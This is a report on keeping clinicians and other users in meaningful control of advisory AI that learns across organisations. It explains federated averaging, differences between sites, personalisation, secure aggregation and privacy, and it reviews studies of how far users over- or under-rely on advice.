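# Keeping people in control of advisory AI that learns from many users: federated decision support

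## What advice systems are and what it means for a person to stay in control

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action or estimates a risk and leaves the decision to a person. The first ones date from the 1960s. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists some recent examples, including COMPAS, which US courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and Viogen, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated gender-based violence. Hospitals use decision-support systems to flag suspicious scans and patients who may soon get worse. This report calls all of these systems "advisers".

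Several hospitals, banks or employers can improve a single adviser together, so that each one's data or decisions affect the advice the others get. This is called shared learning, and it appeals most to small organisations, which have too few cases to train a good model by themselves. It also calls into question the familiar assurance that people remain in control because a person always makes the final decision.

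### Advice, decisions and the cases in between

One way to tell advice from automated decision-making is that advice has no effect until someone acts on it. Software that adjusts a patient's oxygen flow by itself is making decisions, because the flow changes whether or not a nurse looks at the screen.

*The FATE System Iterated* (de Boer, Vethman and colleagues) describes a clear example of an advice system, a prototype for Dutch public prosecutors. The program takes the text of a court case, assigns it to a category such as murder or manslaughter, highlights the paragraphs that led to that category, and returns the five most similar older cases. The prosecutor reads those cases and builds the argument, and can disagree with the category or ignore the suggestions.

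Suppose a nurse on a busy ward has ninety seconds to accept or override an alert that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Accepting the alert starts a standard course of treatment. If ninety seconds is too short to examine the patient, the nurse can add very little to what the software has already computed. The decision is then close to automated, even though the system is formally advisory because nothing happens until the nurse clicks.

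Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, raise the same doubt with a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. The doctor has heard, and believes, that the department's new adviser diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of B, and 11% for a range of rarer conditions. The doctor treats for A. The patient turns out to have one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is very risky. In one sense the doctor decided. In another, as Holm and colleagues put it, the working conditions set the doctor up for the error, and overruling the adviser may have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. (European data-protection guidance, which they quote, asks whether the human involved has the "authority and competence to change the decision", a stricter test than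 whether a human was present.)

### Three ways for one adviser to learn from many users

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patient records. They share an adviser that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and shows an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. The adviser could learn from all three hospitals in different ways.

The hospitals could copy all 10,000 records to one place, where a developer trains a model on them. Whoever runs that place can look through the data when something seems wrong.

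With federated learning, the 10,000 records stay at the hospitals, so nobody sees them all together. Each hospital computes an update to the model from its own patients' records, and a coordinator combines the updates into a shared model.

Or the adviser could learn from how its users respond. Each time a clinician accepts or dismisses an alert, the software stores the response and treats it as evidence about whether the alert was right. Unlike a patient record, which describes what happened to a patient, a stored response describes what a clinician did with the advice. The software stores the same response whether a nurse dismissed an alert because the patient had no infection or because three other alerts were sounding.

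The Dutch prototype uses a version of this last route in which people decide whether the shared model changes. A prosecutor who disagrees with a category can suggest another, and the correction changes how the program groups cases for that prosecutor. The program also aggregates everyone's corrections and shows them to researchers, who may then alter the model for all users, which prompts new corrections. De Boer and colleagues report that one form of feedback, moving a case from one group to another, worked less well than earlier research had led them to expect. Hospitals can also combine the routes, for instance by computing federated updates from accepted and dismissed alerts.

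None of these routes determines what the adviser should learn to predict. Many sepsis models learn from Sepsis-3, a formal definition of when sepsis begins. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three US medical centres, which found that the onset time under this definition does not match the time at which clinicians would start treatment. The paper also notes that few sepsis models have reached practice, and that there is little evidence that those few help much in patient care. Adding hospitals gives a model more examples labelled in the same way, so it does not correct this mismatch.

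Models also differ in whether they change after release. A fixed model gives the same estimate for the same inputs until someone installs a new version, while a model that learns continually keeps changing as new data arrive. Either kind is possible with any of the three routes. For example, the hospitals could train a federated model once and freeze it, or pool their records and retrain every night. Many arrangements fall in between, with a model that stays fixed for some months before a new version replaces it.

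### From permission to control

Hospitals have a standard answer to worries about cases like the nurse's. Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, said in a statement to Schellmann (2026), the author of Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, that decisions remain with its care teams. A diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, carries the line "Humans remain responsible." Written out, the argument runs:

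1. The system only recommends.
2. The user may reject any recommendation.
3. Whoever may reject a recommendation controls the decision.
4. So the user controls the decision.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Software design can ensure that the system only recommends, and a written policy can give people the right to reject its recommendations. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether being allowed to reject a recommendation is enough to keep a person in control.

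A real case illustrates what a successful refusal can take. Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the hospital's software flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

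Hart had time at the bedside and the experience to know what the catheter meant. He also had some luck, in the form of a doctor within earshot who could order something else. What he did not clearly have was permission. By the time the alert reached him it had become an order from a colleague, so even the claim that the system only recommends looks shaky from where he stood. (This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. It is no guide to how often refusals fail.)

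Suppose a nurse at hospital C has the same patient, ninety seconds at a workstation and full permission to override the alert. The screen shows a risk estimate and some vital signs, but the nurse can't see the catheter, which is under a gown down the corridor, and so can reject the alert only by guessing. Permission to guess doesn't give the nurse control over the decision in any sense that would matter to the patient, so the third premise is false as it stands.

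A nurse can sometimes override the system first and examine the patient afterwards, but overriding can create extra work and legal risk for the person who does it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document the choice, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. The work grows with the number of alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser hospital in California, told Schellmann he estimates that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one.

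The nurse can't play safe by rejecting all the advice either. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which remote patients would need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The nurse still has to tell which advice is good, and this is harder because of people's well-documented tendency to let a machine's output replace their own search for information.

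### The nurse's choice as someone else's advice

When an adviser learns from many users, a nurse's decisions can also affect patients the nurse will never meet. Suppose the three hospitals' adviser learns from accepted and dismissed alerts, and nurses at C regularly dismiss alerts for dialysis patients because the standard fluids would harm them. The adviser may come to give such patients lower risk estimates. A nurse at A then sees no alert for a dialysis patient who does have sepsis. The nurses at C made defensible choices about their own patients, but they also changed the care of patients at A without intending to and probably without ever finding out.

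Other hospitals also influence the advice at C, because they supplied 90% of the records behind it. A nurse at C could control every decision on the ward and still have no control over the adviser.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or overrides a single output, such as an error in one patient's radiology report. In systemic oversight, people watch the system over many cases and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. Gaube and colleagues assign the two jobs to different people with different information. Learning from users' responses blurs that division, because each override becomes a small contribution to retraining, made by someone who has no authority over retraining and cannot see its results. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in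 which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

A claim that a person is in control therefore needs to specify what the person controls. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary of an article by Scott Robbins, lists this as an open question: the training data, the inputs or the outputs. The nurse at C decides what to do about an output but adds to the training data without choosing to.

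### Four conditions

A definition that fits shared advisers has to cover both the decision at hand and the adviser behind it. On a workable version, a user stays in control when:

- the user can judge the case independently of the advice;
- the user can refuse the advice at a bearable cost;
- the user knows of changes to the adviser and can decline them;
- someone can trace a bad recommendation to its source and answer for it.

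Independent judgement takes skill, time and access to the patient. The user need not be as accurate as the adviser, but must have some grounds for agreeing or disagreeing that the adviser did not supply. Whether a user can bear the consequences of refusing advice is a matter of degree and depends partly on what else is available. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a patient's right to refuse AI is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. The same is true for staff. Hart's refusal helped his patient because a doctor ordered another treatment.

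A single nurse can rarely decline an update to software that a whole hospital runs, but the hospital can test a new version and keep the old one if the new one does worse on the hospital's patients. This counts as staying in control if someone at the hospital has the power to choose and staff are told about changes that affect them. At present, clinicians may have neither a choice about updates nor notice of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns against placing all responsibility on endoscopists who cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or detect that their patients have come to differ from those the model learned from. It proposes dividing responsibility among developers, healthcare organisations and clinicians.

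Other authors have drawn up similar lists. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that asks for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and practical ability to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These are conceptual proposals, so their agreement shows that the authors find the same things plausible, not that meeting the conditions prevents harm. Neither list includes a power to decline changes, which shared learning makes pressing. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* covers the overseer's willingness to make the effort, which the four conditions leave out. A nurse could meet all four and still click "accept"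 out of habit, and so have control without using it.

### Meaningful human control

Much of this comes from an account that two philosophers developed with autonomous weapons in mind. Diplomats and campaigners had been demanding "meaningful human control" over these weapons without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions.

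The first is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. A model can perform well on past data and still fail this test. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at low risk of death. Hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where they did well, and the algorithm learned from their good outcomes without accounting for the care that produced them.

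The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and appreciates that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders carry the responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. All of them act in good faith, but none meets both requirements. The developers of a shared sepsis adviser and the nurses who use it could be in the same position.

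Independent judgement and the ability to refuse advice without undue burden help meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because they let people bring facts that the model lacks into the decision. The alert in Hart's case did not respond to the patient's kidneys, but Hart and the physician did, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system. Their tracing condition is close to the requirement that someone can trace a bad recommendation and answer for it. The power to decline changes protects both tracking and tracing, since an update can alter what the adviser responds to and leave users with an outdated understanding of it. The four conditions are stricter in one respect, because they require that the person making the decision has some control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human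 control when it tracks the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of its operator.

One objection is that we cannot identify who is in control by asking whose reasons a system tracks. Suppose the reason to treat a patient is that treatment will save her life. Everyone has that reason, so we cannot single out one person as responsible because the system responds to it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that the reasons that matter belong to people through their roles. For example, a supervisor has a commitment to her own students, and an AI agent that handles her correspondence should track that commitment as hers. They accept that this limits the account to cases where the system tracks the reasons of an identifiable role-holder.

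A shared adviser has many role-holders, and their reasons can conflict. Suppose hospital A has enough staff to examine every flagged patient and wants a low alert threshold, while hospital C has two nurses on at night and wants fewer false alarms. Each preference follows from the duties of the people who work there, and a single threshold cannot satisfy both. Letting each hospital set its own threshold would settle that dispute, but they would still share the underlying model, including the definition of sepsis it learned and the weight it gives to each vital sign.

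## How federated learning trains one adviser from many organisations

Federated learning began with phones. The text and photographs on them could improve typing suggestions and photo software, but much of this data is private and there is a lot of it to copy to a data centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the data on the phones and sending the model to them. Hospitals have a similar problem, because privacy law and their own policies often stop them from pooling patient records. They too usually start with federated averaging, the method McMahan and colleagues proposed.

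### One round of federated averaging

A trained model is essentially a list of numbers, known as weights. In a simple sepsis model each symptom has one weight. A positive weight means that the symptom raises the estimated risk, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Large models have millions of weights with no such plain meaning, but hospitals can train them in the same way. One round has four steps:

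1. The coordinator sends the current shared model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which changes the weights.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights and keeps its records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of records. The result is the shared model for the next round.

As a formula, the averaging step is

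$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that hospital $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of records it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all the hospitals. The rounds continue until the shared model stops improving or reaches a set number of rounds.

If each hospital took one small training step, computed from all of its records, before sending back its weights, the average would be exactly what one step on the pooled records would have produced. But training takes many steps, and exchanging weights after each one is slow. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each participant take many steps between averages, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

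The drawback is that the local models drift apart between averages, and averaging two good models can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues showed this by training pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, their average did better than either network on the full set of training images. This is why every participant starts each round from the same model.

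### When one hospital's patients are different

Take the three hospitals that share a sepsis adviser, with 6,000 records at A, 3,000 at B and 1,000 at C. Suppose hospital C treats many dialysis patients, whose blood pressure often drops after a session without any infection. After local training, the weight for low blood pressure is 0.8 at A, 0.6 at B and −0.4 at C. The coordinator computes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.62

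In a logistic model, a common type for estimating risk, the adviser's weight of 0.62 for low blood pressure multiplies the estimated odds of sepsis by about 1.9. The weight from C's own records would multiply them by about 0.67, lowering them by a third. The nurses at C therefore receive advice that contradicts their own hospital's data.

More rounds don't remove the disagreement, because C's training lowers the weight each time and averaging raises it again. Counting the hospitals equally in the average would lower the shared weight only to 0.33. If A and B kept their present proportions, C would have to supply about 65% of all the records before the shared weight turned negative.

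The average summarises the 10,000 patients as a whole reasonably well but the 1,000 at C poorly, even though nobody has made a mistake. McMahan and colleagues expected this kind of difference because the data on a phone reflect its owner's habits. They called such data "non-IID", meaning not independent and identically distributed. Hospitals differ in who their patients are, which scanners they buy, how they code diagnoses and how readily they treat.

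Pooling the records would not remove the conflict if the model still had only one weight for low blood pressure. But an analyst with all 10,000 records could see that C was unusual, find out why, and add dialysis to the model's inputs. The three hospitals might then agree. In a federation, developers cannot browse the records this way.

Real federations can be much more lopsided. One of the best known trained a model called EXAM during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, using 16,148 cases from 20 institutions on four continents (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*). EXAM uses a chest X-ray, vital signs, laboratory results and age to estimate how much oxygen support an emergency patient will need 24 and 72 hours later. The paper's supplement lists one site with 2,994 cases and another with 24, so the larger site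 had about 125 times the influence on the average. At one site 4.9% of the patients had tested positive for the virus, while at several others all had.

### What hospitals gain by joining

Despite these differences, the EXAM sites gained a lot from the shared model. Dayan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For oxygen needs at 24 hours, the models that each site trained alone averaged 0.795 on that site's own patients, while the shared model scored 0.920. The gap was wider on patients from all the sites, where the local models averaged 0.667.

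EXAM also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that took no part in its training. At the largest, it identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and correctly predicted neither outcome for 88% of the others.

Five of the 20 sites had fewer than a hundred cases, too few to train a good model of this kind, which probably explains part of the average gain. The scores also measure how well the predictions matched the treatment that patients received. Dayan and colleagues point out that many patients early in the pandemic got high-flow oxygen as a precaution, whether or not they needed it, and that this could skew the predictions.

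Larger hospitals seem to gain much less. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. Experts had already converted the records to a common format, so differences in coding mattered less than they did for EXAM. Federated training performed nearly as well as training on pooled records, and 5 to 10 rounds produced most of the improvement. But even in the best-performing version, pooling raised the average AUC only from 0.810 for local models to 0.816.

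The gains went mainly to hospitals with little data. In this study, local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, found a similar pattern at 21 Brazilian hospitals, where the substantial gains were mostly at those with fewer than 500 patients. Federation also helped some types of model more than others, raising the average AUC by about 0.06 for a small neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

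If the same pattern held for the three hospitals with the sepsis adviser, A could leave the federation and lose little. C, which also has the least influence on the shared model, would lose most of its benefit from the adviser. C's right to refuse the shared advice would therefore be worth less than A's, because its alternative is a model trained on 1,000 records.

The broader literature mostly supports federation. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 medical studies of federated learning and related methods. Decentralised models were more accurate than local ones in 83% of comparisons, and pooled models were more accurate than decentralised ones in 78%. Where the pooled and decentralised models both scored at least 0.80, the usual gap was roughly one percentage point. The review did not try to correct for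 publication bias, so failed federations may be missing from these figures.

Diniz and colleagues also found that the federated model's advantage over local models was smallest for sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects. This weakness matters for an adviser meant to catch sepsis. They suggest that averaging dilutes the signal from rare cases, which vary in how they present and are unevenly spread across hospitals.

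### Fitting the shared model to each hospital

C can also share only part of its model with the other hospitals. The early layers of a neural network condense a patient's record into a summary, and the final layer turns that summary into a risk. Under a method called FedPer, the hospitals average the early layers, and each keeps a final layer trained on its own patients. If the weight for low blood pressure were in the final layer, C could keep its −0.4 and still benefit from early layers trained on 10,000 records. Similarly, Burkhart and colleagues fitted a separate small classifier to each health system's data on top of the larger model.

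C could also mix the two models. An equal mix gives low blood pressure a weight of (0.62 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.11, which makes it almost neutral. For the weight to be negative, C's own model would have to make up at least about 61% of the mix. C could choose the proportion by testing several on records it had kept out of training.

Whether 0.11 is better than −0.4 depends on how far C can trust its own data. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 patients had sepsis, including 7 of the 200 with low blood pressure. Those counts give a weight of about −0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 0.4. C's records therefore suggest that 0.62 is wrong for its patients, but they can't establish that low blood pressure goes with lower risk there. A mix is sensible given this uncertainty, and C should move towards its own model as it collects more records.

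There is some evidence on how well keeping a local part works, though not yet from separate hospitals. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, a 2026 project, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. (OMOP is a common format for health records.) They compared local models, federated averaging and FedPer in three test settings:

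| Training method | Setting 1: average | Setting 1: worst hospital | Setting 2: average | Setting 2: worst hospital | Setting 3: average | Setting 3: worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.731 | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.669 |
| Federated averaging | 0.806 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| FedPer | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.680 | 0.673 |

Higher scores are better, but the measure differs between settings, so scores are comparable only within a setting. FedPer clearly helped in setting 1, especially at the worst-served hospital. It made almost no difference in setting 2, and in setting 3 it lost the small gain that averaging had produced. Training on pooled data scored 0.86 in setting 2 and 0.75 in setting 3, higher than any of these methods.

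The "hospitals" were artificial. For one dataset, MIMIC-IV, the researchers divided real records from a single Boston medical centre into parts. The other, Synthea, consists of simulated patients. Users can set how the software splits the data, according to the project's code page, Manjah and Remacle's *Personalized Federated Framework with Flower & Docker for OMOP-CDM Multi-Hospital Readmission*. An artificial split can reproduce differences in the mix of patients, but not differences in how hospitals code sepsis or which brand of monitor they buy. Manjah and colleagues say that work on a real multi-site deployment is under way.

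Another remedy is to change the goal of training. Federated averaging is designed to minimise the average error over all the records, so C's error counts for a tenth of that average. The hospitals could instead choose the model with the lowest error at the worst-served hospital.

The standard objection to this is levelling down, or reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off. Suppose the current model misjudges 10% of patients at A, 12% at B and 30% at C, and an alternative misjudges 25% at A, 25% at B and 28% at C. The rule would select the alternative, even though, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients respectively, it makes 20 fewer errors at C and 1,290 more at A and B. If no model could do better than 30% at C, the rule would rank all models with that error rate at C equally, as long as their error rates at A and B were no higher than 30%.

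This is a good reason to limit the rule, but not a reason to deny C extra weight. The hospitals could agree to improve the worst result as long as no hospital does worse than it would with its own local model. Adjusting the model locally can also avoid the trade-off, because C's final layer doesn't affect patients at A. In setting 1 of the readmission study, FedPer raised both the worst hospital's score and the average. The choice of goal affects whose patients bear the errors, and hospitals have as good a claim to make that choice as engineers do.

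Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that federation can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. An overall average would hide these imbalances, so people need results for each site to see them. Yet *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 review of 22 studies, found that none explicitly analysed fairness or results by patient subgroup.

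### What stays private

Federated learning keeps the records at the hospital, so there is no central copy of everyone's data for someone to steal or misuse. But the weights that leave the hospital depend on the records and can reveal something about them. McMahan and colleagues give the simple example of a model trained on phones that has one weight for each word. The weights that change show exactly which words a phone's owner typed. Larger networks are harder to read in this way, though Dayan and colleagues cite research that reconstructed training images from a model's updates.

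Secure aggregation addresses part of this problem. It is a set of cryptographic techniques that let the coordinator learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single update. Suppose each hospital first multiplies its weight by its share of the records, giving 0.48 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.04 for C. Each pair of hospitals then agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Say A and B pick 5, A and C pick 2, and B and C pick 7. The messages are:

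- A sends 0.48 + 5 + 2 = 7.48
- B sends 0.18 − 5 + 7 = 2.18
- C sends −0.04 − 2 − 7 = −9.04

The random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds the messages, leaving 0.62. Because the coordinator doesn't know these numbers, it cannot work out what any one hospital contributed. Practical versions draw the random numbers from a much larger range and can still work if a hospital loses its connection halfway through.

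This protection fails if A and B share their contributions with each other, because they can subtract them from the total to recover C's. The finished model may also reveal information about the patients whose data trained it, however carefully the coordinator computed the sum. Delgado Fernandez, Brennecke and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning*, note that secure computation leaves this kind of reverse-engineering as an open problem.

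The usual answer is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one patient's record. The noise can make the model less accurate. (Dayan and colleagues tried sending only the largest 25% of the weight changes, and the model performed about as well. But sending less information doesn't by itself guarantee how little an attacker can infer.)

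It is hard to say how much privacy medical federations achieve in practice. Diniz and colleagues found that studies reported their privacy techniques rarely and inconsistently. They also judged that the usually negligible loss in performance at a noise level of 0.001 reflected only superficial protection.

Secrecy also makes the adviser harder to control. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only 0.62, so the developers can't tell that C's weight was negative, which someone responsible for C's patients would want them to notice. Hiding the individual updates also makes it harder to screen out a faulty or malicious one.

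Keeping the records in place also does not give patients a say in what hospitals do with them. Ethics boards at most of the EXAM sites waived informed consent. That may well have been reasonable in a pandemic, but whether the method protects privacy is a separate question from whether patients gave permission.

### What is in use

The clearest everyday example of federated learning is a phone keyboard, where a bad suggestion delays the user by a second or two. *Principles and Components of Federated Learning Architectures* (Al Nasim, Soshi and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Gboard, which uses federated learning to improve its typing predictions.

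Few studies of federated learning in medicine involve real-world use. *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, a 2024 systematic review by Teo, Jin and colleagues, found that only 5.2% of 612 articles involved a real-life application. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a smaller review from January 2026, found that 13% of studies reported real-world clinical deployment. The two reviews selected different studies, so the higher figure doesn't show that deployment increased.

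"Real" can also mean several things. In the cardiovascular review, nine of the 22 studies used data from separate sites and eight relied mainly on simulated federations. Six tested the model on a site left out of training or on other external data. A study can use separate sites and test on external data without any clinician seeing the model's advice.

EXAM shows that successfully training a model across institutions does not by itself put an adviser into use. The team completed 140 separate training runs between August and October 2020 and made the model public by the end of October. When the results appeared in 2021, no regulator had approved EXAM. Dayan and colleagues stated that it was for research only and planned further tests in working hospitals. The project showed that 20 institutions could train a model together within months, but it did not establish whether clinicians made better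 decisions with it.

Newer projects have made practical progress. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported in September 2026 that seven hospitals, in countries from Sweden to Romania, were testing the DataTools4Heart platform on real clinical data. The team has had to adapt its software to catch coding errors and is comparing ways to handle missing information. The platform is for researchers analysing heart data across hospitals, so it does not yet advise doctors treating patients. In Germany, *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (2026) describes training software to mark out regions in microscope images of tissue, using hospitals' own clinical computer systems behind their firewalls.

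Banks want to learn from one another's customers without giving customer data to competitors. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues discuss financial firms as promising candidates for federated learning rather than established users, with uses such as assessing credit risk. They also note that an alliance of large banks with a shared model could draw antitrust scrutiny, a problem hospitals seldom face, and that it is unclear how the authorities would respond.

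### Trained once or still learning

A federated adviser usually stops learning before it is put into use, even though its training takes many rounds. EXAM went through 200 rounds in a training run, all before release, and the team published a fixed model. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* found in 2022 that 12 of its 13 studies used offline learning, in which training ends before use begins, though that sample is small and fairly old.

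A fixed model is much easier for a hospital to control. Hospital C can test it on its own patients, see that it handles low blood pressure badly, and decline or adjust it. The test result remains valid until C's patients or practices change. If the shared model changes every month, C has to repeat the test every month, and its staff have to keep up with the changes.

Some designers want an adviser that keeps learning. *Design of a Human-in-the-Loop Centered AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Steffny, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) describes plans for ViKI pro, a German system that suggests care measures to nurses for problems with pain and mobility. A nurse accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the nurse's assessment goes into a database for future training. The team planned to pilot federated learning in two care facilities, which would combine two of the ways an adviser can learn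 from many users. The design also creates a feedback loop, because the suggestions influence the decisions that later train the model.

Steffny and colleagues present the nurse's choice as a way to strengthen professional identity and to make clear that the software is only an assistant. Nurses keep the final say over each care plan. Their feedback would also help train an adviser for another facility, and the design includes a review before that feedback enters the database. Much depends on who carries out the review and whether both facilities take part.

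The same question arises for each new version of a shared model. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, recommends that federations define who approves model updates and keep logs of the training. The voting rule matters too, because if the three hospitals voted in proportion to the number of records they hold, hospital A could approve every update alone.

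## Whether users defer too much to learned advice

After a hospital approves a version of the adviser, its staff still have to decide how far to follow it for each patient. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have been right. For example, a nurse might start fluids on a false sepsis alert when a look under the gown would have revealed a dialysis catheter. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement, as when a nurse dismisses a true alert because the patient looks well.

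One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Errors of omission are harder to count because the log records when a nurse accepts a false alert, but not when a nurse is reassured by the absence of one.

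### Measuring reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers often measure how far people move towards it:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a nurse first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the adviser estimates 60%, and the nurse settles on 50%. The weight on advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the nurse ignored the advice, and 1 means that the nurse adopted it. (The measure has no value when the first estimate already equals the advice.)

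Whether a weight of 0.75 on the advice is too high depends on whether the nurse or the adviser is usually closer to the truth. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight on the advice is the nurse's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the nurse's typical error is twice the adviser's, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so 0.75 is about right. If the adviser's typical error is twice the nurse's, the best weight is 0.2, so 0.75 is much too high.

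For diagnoses and other answers that are either right or wrong, researchers record a first judgement, the advice and a final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) counted all eight in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish physicians and medical students, who had to tell a normal ear from an acute infection or a build-up of fluid. The participants then saw the photographs again with advice they believed came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the advice, which was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

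| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 | Agreement throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 | Gave up a right answer that the advice supported |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 | Advice corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 | Under-reliance |
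| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 | Reached the right answer unaided |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 | Error remained |

In 3,632 cases a participant received right advice and ended up with the right answer, but in 2,848 of them the participant had given that answer before seeing any advice. Agreement with an adviser is therefore very weak evidence that the user relied on it. A hospital that logs only whether alerts were accepted or dismissed cannot tell whether an alert changed a nurse's decision. Two nurses might each accept 90% of alerts, one after examining every patient and the other without examining any.

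Under-reliance was over four times as common as over-reliance, but the advice was right six times as often as it was wrong, so participants had many more chances to reject good advice. They made the two errors at similar rates when they had the chance. Of those who started out wrong and received correct advice, 49% stayed wrong, while 54% of those who started out right and received wrong advice ended up wrong.

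The 284 cases in the second row are a useful check on all this. These participants had the right answer, received advice that agreed with it, and then changed to a wrong one. The advice can't explain that, so people evidently change some answers on a second look anyway, in about 9% of such cases. This is far below 54%, which suggests that wrong advice caused most of the switching away from right answers, although people may waver more over difficult images. (The counts also imply a final accuracy of 70%, while Hedman and colleagues report a rise from 64% to 75%. The mismatch lies in the images with right advice, so the 746 or the 284 may be too high.)

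The patterns also miss some cases of over-reliance. In 411 cases, the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were all wrong. In some of these, the participant might have found the right answer by testing how the eardrum moved, which can't be done from a photograph. Someone on a ward who skips an available check because the adviser has confirmed their first impression has also relied too much on the advice.

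### When the advice is wrong

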